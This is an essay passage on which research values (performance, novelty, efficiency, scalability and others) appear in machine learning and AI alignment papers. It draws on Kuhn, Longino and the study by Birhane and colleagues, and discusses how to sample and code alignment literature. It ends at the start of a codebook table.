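# Which research values dominate AI alignment papers, and how they shape research agendas

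## What is a research value, and how can a paper reveal one?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend. A research value is a property that researchers treat as making a piece of research good, such as novelty or rigour, which is the strength of the link between a paper's evidence or proof and its claim. Alignment researchers, like those in any field, share such values, and their writing reflects them. The following sentence is invented but resembles many in the abstracts of alignment papers: "We introduce a simple training method that needs no human labels, cuts harmful answers by 40 per cent on three standard benchmarks, and keeps working as models grow larger."

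Nearly every phrase in the example sentence appeals to a research value. "Introduce" presents the method as new, and "simple" is praise. Doing without human labels appeals to efficiency, since paying people to judge a model's answers is expensive. The 40 per cent figure quantifies performance. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets readers compare the method with its rivals, and using three of them suggests generality, meaning that the result holds beyond the models, tasks or people studied. The last clause claims scalability, meaning that the method keeps working at a manageable cost with more data, larger models or more capable systems. The imaginary authors never argue that these properties are worth having. They expect readers to agree already, which makes the sentence evidence of what a field values.

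Alignment papers include conference papers, preprints, laboratory reports and long posts on research forums, and they come from several lines of work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. Raters rank answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and researchers then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations to explain how it turns inputs into outputs. Red-teamers pose as ill-intentioned users and try to make a system misbehave. Scalable oversight researchers look for ways to supervise models whose abilities or knowledge exceed the supervisor's. Agent foundations, the most theoretical strand, uses mathematics and conceptual analysis to study what it means for any agent to have goals and make decisions.

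Where a study draws the boundary of alignment research affects which values it finds. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, point out that the borders of a discipline affect who counts as an expert in it and which norms its members use to evaluate research. Dung, in *Values in science and AI alignment research*, looks only at empirical studies and sets mathematical and conceptual work aside. That is a reasonable choice for a philosopher interested in experiments, but a corpus (the set of papers a study analyses) limited in the same way would make the field look more devoted to experiments than it is.

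### Kuhn's list and Longino's objection

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) uses a definition from the philosophy of science, in which a value of an entity is a property that people consider desirable for that kind of entity. Speed, for example, is a value in an antelope but not in a bridge. The paper applies this definition to 100 influential machine learning papers.

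The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn gave the classic list of values for scientific theories in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*. In his account, a good theory should be accurate, meaning that its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations. It should be consistent, both internally and with accepted theories about related parts of nature. It should have broad scope, with consequences that extend far beyond what it was first meant to explain. It should be simple, bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise seem isolated. And it should be fruitful, revealing new phenomena or unnoticed relationships among known ones.

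Kuhn agreed with the traditional view that these criteria matter greatly, but argued that they do not dictate a choice, because each is imprecise and they conflict with one another. When astronomers had to choose between Ptolemy's earth-centred system and Copernicus's sun-centred one, accuracy did not separate the two until Kepler drastically revised the Copernican system, more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the accepted physics, which explained how stones fall and how water pumps work, required a stationary earth. Simplicity favoured Copernicus in only one sense. Computing a planet's position took about as much labour in either system, but Copernicus needed only one circle per planet to explain the rough features of planetary motion, while Ptolemy needed two, so two astronomers who both valued simplicity could disagree about which theory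 was simpler.

"Scalability" is similarly imprecise. It can mean that a method stays efficient and effective on a larger model, or that it still works once the model is more capable than the people supervising it. Dung notes that researchers disagree about how far techniques for aligning current systems will carry over to systems with superhuman abilities. The invented sentence refers to models that "grow larger", so it supports only the first, weaker claim, though a hopeful reader could easily mistake it for the stronger one.

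Kuhn's criteria are for judging theories, but most alignment papers offer something else, such as a training method, a measurement or a set of test questions. In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) read 100 computer science abstracts and arrived at ten research values: performance, novelty, efficiency, generalizability, openness, simplicity, understanding, integrity (which covers fairness, privacy and ethics), societal implications and usability. Simplicity is also on Kuhn's list, and generalizability is close to his criterion of scope. Performance takes roughly the place of accuracy, which is a theory's agreement with the world, though a high-performing method may only have beaten another method.

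The philosopher Helen Longino argued in her 1996 essay *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* that the choice of which list of values to use is partly social. Data alone never determine which theory to accept, so scientists need further criteria, and philosophers had tended to treat simplicity, scope and the like as neutral guides to truth. Longino offered a second list, drawn from the writing of feminist scientists. It keeps agreement with the data but replaces the other criteria with novelty, theories that give equal standing to different kinds of entity, explanations in which causes act on each other, applicability to human needs, and "diffusion of power", meaning research that does not require arcane expertise or expensive equipment.

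Comparing the lists shows how much the traditional one assumes. Consistency with accepted theories is a good guide to truth only if those theories are true, and simplicity is a good guide only if the world is simple. Longino's example is the economic model that treats the head of a household as its only actor and assumes that the other members have the same interests. It is simpler than a model with several actors, but it hides any conflict within the household. She argued that the reasons for relying on a criterion depend on context, and that a community has to keep its standards public and open to criticism, including from people who do not share them. She did not conclude that the traditional criteria are always harmful or that all lists are equally good.

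Her "diffusion of power" applies where experiments need large computers. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer scientists about leaderboards, the public rankings of AI models by score. One said that reviewers sometimes asked why a study had not used larger models, which no academic budget could have paid for. The reviewers may have been asking for generality in good faith, but their question still affects who can take part in the research.

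*Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, which is sceptical of this whole vocabulary, objects to calling the criteria of theory choice "values". Two people can legitimately hold contradictory values, whereas if they disagree about a fact, at least one of them is wrong, so the word suggests that scientists pick their criteria as they please. This objection seems partly right for alignment. Researchers can be wrong about whether a benchmark score supports a claim about a system in use, even if their whole community agrees. But Longino's point still holds for how much a field should prize such scores compared with proofs, or with slow work on badly understood problems. The term "research value" is best taken as a description of what researchers treat as good, which leaves open whether they are right.

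### Research values and human values

The word "value" is ambiguous in alignment research, because "value alignment" is already the name of a research problem. *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem* (Nyrup, 2026), a review of a book on the subject, gives the standard definition of that problem as the challenge of ensuring that AI systems pursue goals or encode values that match human values and interests. Human values are what people care about and what AI systems are meant to respect, whereas research values are what researchers admire in each other's work.

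Studies of research values can look like studies of the human values that AI is meant to align with. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define human values and rely heavily on people's preferences as a stand-in. This finding concerns the target the papers set for AI. Someone reading the same papers for research values would ask why preferences appealed to the researchers, and might well find that preferences are cheap to collect and easy to score.

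Both kinds often appear in one sentence. In the invented example, "cuts … by 40 per cent" appeals to a research value, while "harmful" depends on someone's judgement about what a machine should not say. Dung calls such statements mixed claims, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova's term for empirical claims in which the definition of at least one variable includes a moral, prudential or political judgement. In a well-known 2022 paper on RLHF, Bai, Jones and colleagues let paid crowdworkers decide which answers were helpful and harmless. They considered this sufficient for exploring "technical alignment", the problem of making a system do what its designers want, as opposed to the ethical problem of choosing what to want.

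Researchers could arguably keep ethics out of the science by phrasing results conditionally, such as "if 'harmful' means what these raters took it to mean, then the method reduces harm." Dung argues that alignment researchers mostly do not write this way, but the evidence is thin. The essay discusses only a handful of studies, and Dung concedes that confirming the claim would take a comprehensive review of the literature.

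A few properties are both human values and research values. Fairness, for example, is a human value when people want an AI system to treat them fairly, and a research value when reviewers think better of a paper for studying it.

### What authors state, what they hold and what the field rewards

An author who compares a new method with the top model on a leaderboard has stated a research value in print, even if the author privately thinks leaderboards are worthless. Whether the comparison helped to get the paper accepted is a separate question. Studies of research values often fail to distinguish between the values stated in a paper, the author's own beliefs, and what helps a paper get accepted. In *Values in Science*, the philosophers Elliott and Korf explain why these can differ. They find four meanings of "value" in the literature on science: a criterion for choosing, any factor that causally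 influences scientists, a belief about what is desirable, and the desirable thing itself. They observe that institutions can establish criteria for choice even when individual scientists do not believe that what the criteria promote is desirable.

Interviews by Sadeghi and colleagues show that a researcher can follow a standard in print while doubting it. All three interviewees in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, said that reviewers expect comparisons with state-of-the-art models; one called it "a tradition". Researchers in human–computer interaction and in systems and privacy reported no such pressure, and those in systems and privacy said their fields judge work on theoretical guarantees such as formal proofs. However, this contrast rests on one to three people in each field. The study also reports that all eight interviewees distrusted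 leaderboard rankings but still used them as rough guides. Yet five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the interviews, and the study's own tally has only six raising this attitude, which it calls pragmatic scepticism.

A paper's text is direct evidence of the research values it states. It is also indirect evidence of what the research community rewards. Birhane and colleagues argue that authors write conference submissions to win the approval of reviewers from their own community, and so display what they believe that community wants. Those beliefs could be mistaken. The text is weak evidence of the values authors hold privately.

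To learn what experts think is worth doing, one has to ask them. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 experts to rate the importance and tractability of areas of AI reliability and security research from a list of 105. Importance meant that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Tractability meant that about $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. Such answers show experts' priorities in a way no abstract does, but they depend on the surveyors' definitions. An expert who most admires slow theoretical work, for example, has to rate it low on tractability. Only about a tenth of the 515 people invited took part, and some average scores are based on three or four replies.

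People may also describe the scientist they would like to be. *Who Believes in the Storybook Image of the Scientist?* cites preliminary results in which scientists named honesty and objectivity among the most important virtues of their profession. It also cites a large survey in which researchers funded by the US National Institutes of Health saw their typical colleague's behaviour as closer to secrecy and self-interest than to science's traditional norms. People sometimes endorse pursuing rewards. In the survey behind *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture*, a small majority said that researchers should change their research interests to get funding. Kuhn similarly remarks, in a footnote that Longino quotes, that a sensible young scientist will choose the theory that promises "the concrete successes for which scientists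 are normally rewarded".

Evidence about rewards has to come from outcomes such as acceptances, citations, grants and jobs. Almost every author claims novelty, for example, but the evidence on whether reviewers reward it is mixed. *Position* (2024), a paper in favour of publishing negative results in machine learning, argues that reviewers over-reward new methods with better scores, so hardly anyone re-implements and compares existing ones. But *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a 2016 study by Boudreau and colleagues, who randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals and found that highly novel proposals received lower scores. Random assignment rules out harsher evaluators as the explanation, but the novel proposals may still have been weaker in other ways. The two claims can both be true if authors use "novelty" both for a new method that improves a familiar score and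 for an idea far from what evaluators already know. Reviewers may reward the first and penalize the second.

### Reading papers and counting words

Because a word can hide differences of this kind, researchers who want to know what papers state have mostly had to read them. In qualitative content analysis, a systematic form of reading, people called coders label passages using a codebook, which contains explicit written rules for each label. This labelling is called coding. They then interpret and count the labels.

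Counting keywords is much faster than reading the papers, but it can't distinguish praise from other uses of a word. A search for "simple" counts "a simple framework" and "simple baselines fail" alike, though only the former praises simplicity. It also misses research values that authors convey without naming them, which seems to be the usual case. Jiang and colleagues found that authors occasionally write "novel solution" or "generalizable method", but more often use stock phrases such as "propose a technique", which implies novelty, or "works in a variety of tasks", which implies generality. They added such phrases to their search list, but someone has to read the papers first to find them. Birhane and colleagues also tried automatic labelling and found that it skewed the results towards values that are easy to spot.

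Citation counts show which papers other researchers took up, so they are evidence about rewards, but they don't explain why those papers were cited. A researcher may cite a paper to borrow its benchmark, to dispute its conclusion, or because a reviewer asked for the reference. Coding can identify the research values a much-cited paper appeals to, but we also need to code rarely cited papers to find out whether those appeals were related to the citations.

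## What did the first close reading of machine learning papers find?

Birhane and colleagues were the first to read machine learning papers this way. They took the 100 most cited papers from the 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 editions of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the field's most prestigious conferences. Choosing years a decade apart reduced the risk of mistaking a passing fashion for a lasting standard. They labelled more than 3,500 sentences from the papers' abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions, where authors explain why their work matters.

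The researchers began with seven labels for ethical principles and user rights, taken from earlier literature, so that they would notice if these were missing. Then they coded ten randomly chosen papers together, adding a label whenever a sentence praised something not yet on the list and discussing each case until everyone agreed. They coded the whole corpus with the longer list, still adding labels by consensus. They reduced the final 75 labels to 59 reported research values, mostly by merging labels with similar meanings. For example, "accuracy" and "state-of-the-art" joined "performance", and eight labels, including "fast", "low cost" and "memory efficiency", became "efficiency".

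Coders could give a sentence several labels, even if it contained no obvious praise. They labelled "This is a linear convergence rate", a remark about how quickly an algorithm approaches its answer, as valuing efficiency, theoretical guarantees, quantitative evidence and building on recent work. They labelled a complaint that earlier researchers "could only apply their method to linear networks" as valuing flexibility. When two coders labelled the same paper, they agreed only moderately on which research values it contained, though they agreed better on which values were most common overall.

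### Six research values that most papers share

Six research values each appear in more than three quarters of the papers. The published figures are higher than those reported for the same 100 papers in *Automating Ambiguity* (Birhane, 2021), a doctoral thesis with a chapter on an earlier version of the study.

| Research value | 2021 version | 2022 version | Labels combined in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
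| Performance | 87% | 96% | 3 |
| Generalization | 79% | 89% | 3 |
| Building on past work | 79% | 88% | 2 |
| Quantitative evidence | 72% | 85% | none |
| Efficiency | 73% | 84% | 8 |
| Novelty | 63% | 77% | none |

Each percentage is the share of papers that mention a research value in at least one sentence. With about 35 labelled sentences per paper, a common value has many chances to appear, so the percentages reveal little about how much authors cared about it. Authors may care far more about performance than about generalization, or only slightly more.

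Some of the labels also mean less than their names suggest. "Generalization" mostly means that a model does well on data it was not trained on, or on several datasets. Birhane and colleagues found that authors rarely explain why they chose those datasets or why the results should hold beyond them. "Building on past work" means even less, since a paper could receive the label just for stating that a technique has a large literature. Birhane notes that it mostly amounts to citing or mentioning similar work. Nearly every research paper does that, so the 88 per cent figure is not evidence that machine learning researchers value past work unusually highly.

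The finding about novelty is more informative because it comes from reading what authors presented as new. Most emphasized a new method or theoretical result. Very few emphasized applying an existing method in a new area, or a new philosophical argument or synthesis. In their introductions, authors described the limitations of earlier methods to justify the new one, but they rarely criticized the datasets or goals they had inherited. Birhane and colleagues conclude that this kind of novelty has a conservative effect. Researchers compete to improve scores on familiar datasets, and someone who shows that a dataset is harmful or unrealistic gets little credit for originality.

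### What merging labels can and cannot explain

Merging labels can raise a percentage but never lower it, because a paper needs only one of the original labels to qualify. Suppose that 60 of 100 papers praise accuracy and 50 claim a state-of-the-art result. The merged label covers 60 papers if all 50 are among the 60, and all 100 if only 10 papers do both, so the merged total can't be calculated from the two counts alone.

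Merging labels cannot fully explain why performance rose from 87 to 96 per cent. The number of research values fell from 67 in the first preprint to 59 in the published paper, so the authors probably merged more labels. But quantitative evidence and novelty, which absorbed no other labels, rose by 13 and 14 points, more than any of the merged values. The coders may have revised their decisions about individual sentences, or changed how they combined two people's labels for the same paper.

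The same six research values lead in both columns, so the main finding does not depend on the version. Their order is less certain. Efficiency, at 84 per cent, ranks above novelty, at 77, but a paper could qualify for efficiency in eight ways and for novelty in only one. The choice of which labels to merge also affects which research values look dominant. The coders had separate labels for theoretical guarantees, formal analysis, scientific methodology and valid assumptions. Merging these four into "rigour" might well have produced a seventh leading research value. The abstract of the first preprint, from June 2021, listed "researcher understanding" among the six, where later versions list quantitative evidence.

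### Social needs and possible harms

The coders also graded each paper on how it justified its choice of project. In 68 per cent of papers, they found no mention of a need outside the research community. Only 15 per cent gave some justification for linking the project to a social need, and only 4 per cent did so rigorously, which required only as much detail as papers normally give to technical implications. Authors who mentioned a practical use, such as recognizing objects in images, usually did so in the introduction and never returned to it.

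Ninety-eight of the 100 papers mentioned no possible harms. These included papers on identifying people in images, face-swapping and synthesizing video, where surveillance and faked footage are obvious concerns. Of the other two, a 2019 paper on detecting machine-written fake news discussed harms, while the paper introducing SuperGLUE, a benchmark for language understanding, only mentioned them.

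None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. This absence is more convincing because the coders were looking for ethical principles from the start, rather than only recording what caught their attention. Their counts for ethical labels may even be too high. Of the 100 randomly selected labelled sentences in the appendix, two are labelled "beneficence", the ethical principle of doing good. One is about the benefits of using a type of equation solver, and the other is about a training strategy's "beneficial effect" on test results.

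In a July 2021 summary of Birhane and colleagues' paper, Abhishek Gupta of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute suggested that some of the silence about harm, especially in the papers from 2008 and 2009, reflects how recently researchers began to discuss the social effects of AI. This seems right, but it is less of an excuse for the later papers. The corpus also ends just before 2020, when NeurIPS required authors to include a statement of broader impact. A new count would probably find more mentions of harm, though not necessarily better ones. Birhane cites an analysis of the 2020 statements which found that they leaned towards positive consequences and often mentioned negative ones only briefly, if at all.

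### Who wrote the papers

Birhane and colleagues recorded the authors' employers and declared funding. Some of the figures below are based only on employers, and others also include funding. Each percentage is a share of the papers from that period.

| Papers with | 2008/09 | 2018/19 |
|---|---|---|
| An author at a company | 24% | 55% |
| An author at a big technology company | 13% | 47% |
| An author at, or funding from, a company | 45% | 79% |
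| An author at, or funding from, a big technology company | 21% | 66% |

The published paper describes the 79 per cent as a share of "all annotated papers", but the figure covers only those from 2018 and 2019. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, repeated the error, reporting that 79 per cent of the papers analysed had authors with corporate ties. The original paper's appendix lists 53 papers from the later years and 47 from the earlier ones, so the share for the whole corpus is about 63 per cent, and some of the papers counted had corporate funding but no corporate author.

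The 2021 version reported a much steeper rise in corporate authorship, with a company author on 71 per cent of recent papers, compared with 55 per cent in the final version. Brain Networks Laboratory's *What kind of qualities do top ML papers value?* (2021) repeated the higher figure. Merging labels for research values could not have caused the difference between the two versions, so the authors must have changed their records of affiliations or their rule for counting them. The lower figure is the one to use.

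Even so, corporate authors are more common in these papers than in the conferences as a whole. Birhane and colleagues cite a study by Ahmed and Wahed, which found that the share of papers with a corporate author rose from 10 per cent at both conferences in 2005 to 30 per cent at ICML and 35 per cent at NeurIPS in 2019.

### Does efficiency serve scale?

Birhane and colleagues argue that efficiency in these papers usually serves expansion rather than saving resources. A faster training method lets researchers train a larger model in the same time, and a company with thousands of processors can benefit most. They compare this to the Jevons paradox, the observation that people who learn to use a resource more efficiently often end up using more of it. As numerical evidence, they report that efficiency appears as a value in 84 per cent of the papers, but needing few resources appears as a value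 in only 15 per cent of those, or about 13 papers.

That contrast is weaker than it looks, because it depends on how the coders divided up the labels. They gave "requires few resources" its own label but counted low cost and savings in energy, memory and data as efficiency. A paper that praised a method for needing less memory would therefore add to the 84 per cent for efficiency, but not necessarily to the 15 per cent for requiring few resources.

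Birhane and colleagues' reading of the text is better evidence. They report that many papers showed how efficiency made it possible to scale up, while none presented evidence that it could help communities with few resources or reduce the demand for hardware, data or energy. The clearest example is a 2018 paper on IMPALA, a system for training AI agents, which stressed that the system "scales to thousands of machines". But of the ten sentences they selected at random to illustrate efficiency, only the one about IMPALA and one about a dataset of more than 100 million film ratings refer to anything very large. Another describes an image classifier that beats the previous best with 8.4 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and runs 6.1 times faster, which should help a small laboratory. Ten sentences cannot refute a reading of 100 papers, but they suggest that authors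 often praise efficiency without saying what it is for.

LaCroix and Luccioni complain that the field neglects efficiency. They point out that researchers would rank a model that gained 0.5 percentage points of accuracy after a month of computing above one that gained 0.45 after a week. This is compatible with the 84 per cent figure, because researchers may praise efficiency in their papers but rank models on benchmarks that ignore it.

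### The claim that these research values centralize power

Birhane and colleagues' most ambitious conclusion is that researchers define and apply the leading research values in ways that centralize power, benefiting those who are already powerful and neglecting the least advantaged. Their case rests partly on efficiency and performance. The papers measure performance as the average correctness of individual predictions, each counted equally. A system that fails for everyone in a group making up 5 per cent of the test data can still score 95 per cent. Nothing in the papers suggests that their authors considered other ways of averaging.

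Measuring performance also requires data, and the papers often take very large datasets for granted. This favours organizations that can afford to collect and process them. In support, Birhane and colleagues cite Dotan and Milli's *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), which discusses how the rise of deep learning reflected and promoted social and political values. Dotan is also one of the later study's six authors, so this support is not independent. Birhane gives the example of a paper in the corpus where the "real world" looks much like a large email provider's data: it tested its method on a "real-world application", spam filtering with hundreds of thousands of users, and named Yahoo Mail and Gmail as such systems.

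The text supports part of the claim by showing that authors choose measures that can hide failures on minorities, assume access to large datasets, and do not ask who will benefit. The percentages cannot show any of this, because researchers could value performance and efficiency just as often while defining them in terms of access for poor users or small laboratories.

But whether power becomes more concentrated depends on what happens after publication, and finding out would require evidence about who uses the methods, who can afford to, and who gains from them. The corpus includes the paper that introduced PyTorch, a free software library for building neural networks. PyTorch came out of a large company's research, yet it lets people far outside that company build models, so it is hard to tell from the paper alone whether the library spread power or concentrated it. Longino's "diffusion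 of power" would be a reason to praise such a library, and the coders had a label for making work easier for others to use.

The growth in corporate authorship doesn't settle the matter either. Birhane and colleagues describe it as "consistent with" research values that centralize power, and cite other scholars for the stronger claim that companies influence what researchers pursue. Companies might also produce highly cited papers because they have more computers and hire well-known researchers. It would be useful to compare the research values in papers with and without corporate ties, and to test whether those values changed between the two periods. Birhane and colleagues report neither comparison in the published study, and leave differences between years to future work. Jiang and colleagues, who built on the study, also still plan to examine correlations with funding sources and citations.

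### Should the study have used a random sample?

Birhane and colleagues chose highly cited papers because they are unusual, which is also the obvious objection to the corpus. Qualitative researchers, who aim to understand something in depth, often use purposive sampling, which means picking the documents likely to be most informative. Birhane and colleagues argue that influential papers both reflect a field's research values and shape them, because other researchers treat these papers as examples to follow. They add that conference papers are short, so authors have to choose what to emphasize.

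This is a good defence if we want to know which values are praised in the field's most admired papers. A random sample of 100 papers would have included many that few people ever read, and studying them closely might have revealed less about the standards that researchers learn to imitate. But it would have given a better estimate of how common each research value is. The paper accepts that its analysis concerns "this set of papers" and leaves generalization to later work, yet its conclusion describes machine learning as a whole as "frequently neglecting societal needs". Purposive sampling cannot establish how frequently that happens across a discipline. The paper's other broad conclusion, that the discipline is not value-neutral, needs less support, since even a limited set of influential papers can show that researchers make contestable choices about what to prize. An automatic labelling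 of all the papers from both conferences between 2008 and 2020 gave a broadly similar ranking, but the paper warns that this labelling was unreliable.

Choosing papers by citations also affects the comparison between the two periods. Papers from 2008 had more than ten years to collect citations, while those from 2019 had a year or two. The recent half of the corpus is therefore weighted towards work that other researchers could take up quickly, such as a new architecture or a benchmark, over work whose importance takes longer to recognize.

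### How close is this corpus to alignment research?

The newest papers in the corpus are from 2019, so it predates GPT-3 and the chatbots that followed. LaCroix and Luccioni argued in 2022 that two of the leading research values, performance and building on past work, were especially pervasive in research on large language models. They pointed out that the paper introducing GPT-3 reported results on 42 benchmarks but gave no details of training time or computing costs. This example suggests continuity with the older papers, but it is only one paper and gives no evidence about the other four leading values.

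The closest this corpus comes to alignment research is a group of 12 papers on robustness, most of them about adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a model. In the grades printed in the appendix of Birhane and colleagues, 7 of these 12 papers mention a social need, compared with 21 of the other 88. Those grades add up to the 2021 totals rather than the final ones. Six of the seven state the need without justifying the connection. With so few papers the difference could be partly chance, but it makes sense that people who study failures would mention why failures matter. Alignment researchers usually start from the possibility that an AI system will do harm, so the finding that 98 per cent of papers mention no harm is the one least likely to hold for them. The emphasis on performance and quantitative evidence could more easily carry over, at least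 to alignment papers that report experiments.

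## How would you code alignment papers for their research values?

To find out whether alignment papers share these research values, someone has to read them as closely as Birhane and colleagues read machine learning papers. The first step is to choose a question that can be answered from the text, such as "Which properties do alignment papers from 2025 present as making the research good, and how common is each?" Asking what alignment researchers care about would be too broad, since a paper is weak evidence of its authors' private views. Measuring how common each property is requires a representative sample rather than the most cited papers.

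### Deciding what counts as alignment

Defining alignment research as work on making AI systems act as intended leaves many cases open. Researchers use RLHF to make chatbots refuse dangerous requests, but also to make them write better summaries. Before coding starts, someone has to decide whether papers on using RLHF to improve summaries belong in the corpus.

The work of Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, shows how much depends on it. Sociotechnical alignment is the part of the field concerned with whether an AI system's behaviour is socially desirable. They began with 34,135 papers from the ACL Anthology, an online archive of research on computational linguistics, all with English abstracts and published between 2022 and early August 2025. They kept the 1,089 papers that matched at least two of seven search terms, such as "align", "moral"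 and "prefer". Software then sorted these papers into topics, and the researchers discarded ten topics that seemed to be about something else, such as medicine or translation. That left 790. (The appendix gives the number discarded as 373, but the sizes of the ten topics add up to 298, which fits the other totals.)

Three master's students in computational linguistics read the titles and abstracts of all 790 papers and judged that 497 were about alignment. Of these, 291 dealt with social aspects, and the final corpus contains the 281 that were only about text.

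The readers rejected more than a third of the papers that had already passed two filters. Suppose that half of the 497 accepted papers appeal to scalability. The share among all 790 could then be anything from 31 to 69 per cent, depending on what the 293 rejected papers contain. A study with a looser definition of alignment could therefore report a very different figure even if it coded every sentence the same way.

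The three readers had similar training but did not start with the same definition. In a practice round of 50 papers, two of them agreed well with each other and much less well with the third. They discussed the disputed papers, agreed better on the next 50, and coded the rest individually. The improvement suggests that they had come to share a definition, though another team might settle on a different one.

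Discarding whole topics before anyone reads the papers is riskier. One of the ten discarded topics was "agents, environments, and sequential decision-making", with 27 papers. Discarding it may have been reasonable for a study of social desirability, but supervising AI agents is a central alignment problem, so a study of the whole field would need to check those papers individually.

McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, used a stricter test, including only papers that both tried to define value alignment and discussed the challenges of achieving it. This suited their aim of working out a better definition, but in a count of research values it would make the field look more careful about its concepts than it is. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, found that 79 per cent of the papers in their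 sample neither defined nor described what they meant by "values".

A workable rule is to include a work if one of its main stated aims is to make AI systems act as intended, or to find out when and why they do not. The second aim covers papers on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The rule excludes a paper that uses RLHF only to improve summaries. Researchers should also list the works they reject and the reason for each, so that others can redo the count with a different inclusion rule.

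### Where to find the papers

A keyword search is easy to repeat, but it finds only papers that use the expected words. A theoretical paper on corrigibility, meaning an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, might match none of the seven terms that Dönmez and Falenska used. McKinlay and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of published research, and found 734 papers, of which 128 passed their first screening. They then added 44 more from those papers' bibliographies, so the keyword search had missed about a quarter of the 172 papers they had at that stage.

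Citations can also be used to find papers. Smart and colleagues chose four influential papers, collected 576 later works that cited them, and kept 94 after reading. This method can find papers with unusual vocabulary, but only if they cite one of the starting papers. Because all four were about learning from human feedback, the corpus leans towards that approach. Starting from several papers in each line of work, including interpretability and agent foundations, would reduce this bias. Following references backwards would also help, because following citations forwards only finds papers newer than the starting ones.

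Conference lists include every accepted paper, so anyone can download the papers and check whether a study left any out. But because reviewers chose those papers, a study based on them can't separate what alignment researchers praise from what reviewers accept. The lists also leave out preprints that never reached a conference, reports on laboratories' own sites and posts on research forums.

Those omissions matter more in alignment than in most fields. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) collected only 707 alignment papers from the preprint server arXiv, compared with 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated discussion site for researchers, and 1,326 items from blogs and websites. Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv. A study that ignored the forum would therefore miss mostly theoretical work and probably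 overstate how much the field cares about benchmarks.

However, the ratio of three posts to each preprint is too high. Kirchner and colleagues noticed that their count of preprints dropped sharply after 2019, suspected they had missed recent work, and trained software to look for it. With the additional papers included, the number of preprints was growing about as fast as the number of forum posts. Their figures also date from 2022, so a new study would need new data, particularly from AI companies' sites.

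Researchers can cover all these places with a stratified random sample. They divide the literature into groups, called strata, and draw at random from each. Jiang and colleagues did this for computer science, drawing 12 abstracts from each of 86 conferences and journals, spread over ten years. For alignment, the strata could be conference papers, other preprints, laboratory reports and forum posts.

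Sampling equal numbers from each group makes the groups easy to compare, but it can distort the overall figure. Suppose 70 per cent of the sampled preprints and 10 per cent of the sampled forum posts appeal to benchmark performance. With equal numbers of each, the overall figure is 40 per cent. If forum posts make up three-quarters of the literature, the correct figure is 25 per cent. Since nobody knows the true proportions well, it is best to publish a figure for each group and treat any overall figure as rough.

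Some forum posts are finished research and others are passing thoughts, so the study needs a minimum standard for including them, such as making and defending a research claim. The same work may appear as a forum post, a preprint and a conference paper, and the researchers should count it once and record every place it appeared. They should also limit the sample to one or two works per author. Stuart Armstrong's name was on 154 of the 988 works that Kirchner and colleagues grouped under the foundations of alignment, so a random sample of that group could give his taste too much weight.

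### How much text to label at once

Kirilenko and Stepchenkova (2016), in *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification*, distinguish three units of text. The sampling unit is what researchers draw from the literature, here a paper or post. The coding unit is the text that receives a label, and the context unit is the surrounding text a coder reads to understand it. They note that sentences, paragraphs and documents are usually hard to fit into a single category, which is a good reason to allow several labels for each.

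McKinlay and colleagues labelled passages, which preserve more of an argument than single sentences do. But coders may then disagree about where each passage begins and ends, as well as how to label it. *Nomothetic and idiographic determinants of dietary lapses and adherence*, a 2026 study of dieters' written answers, measured the two kinds of disagreement separately. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its coders scored 0.47 for deciding how many units an answer contained and 0.88 for labelling the units. Using sentences avoids most of the disagreement about boundaries because these are already marked, although Jiang and colleagues report that their software sometimes split abstracts in the wrong place.

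Smart and colleagues instead answered 13 questions about each paper as a whole. This works better for finding what a paper lacks, since no single sentence can show that its authors never define their terms. For research values, labelling individual sentences is more useful, because another person can see the exact words behind each label. Coders should still read the whole abstract or section before labelling any of it.

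The study also needs a rule for which parts of a paper to read. Abstracts are short and easy to compare, but authors often leave their doubts for the discussion, and Jiang and colleagues warn against using their abstract sentences to draw conclusions about full papers. Forum posts may have no abstract at all. Reading every work's introduction and conclusion, plus any abstract, would treat the formats more equally.

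### A working codebook

Coders need explicit exclusion rules as well as a list of value names. In the appendix to the study by Birhane and colleagues, for example, the label "simplicity" is applied to a sentence explaining that the lower layers of a neural network "detect simple features". That sentence describes how a network works and does not seem to praise simplicity, so an explicit exclusion rule would have kept the label off it.

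*The Impact of Cybervictimization on the Self-Management of Chronic Conditions*, an interview study, used a standard codebook format that prevents some of these mistakes. Each entry has a label, a short description, instructions on when to use it and when not to, and an example. The draft below follows the same format, with a difficult case as the example. The first four research values are common in machine learning generally, and the last three are specific to alignment. The final entry is there because some researchers want to make AI safer without speeding up the development of more powerful systems.

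| Research value | Definition | Label a sentence if | Do not label it if | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
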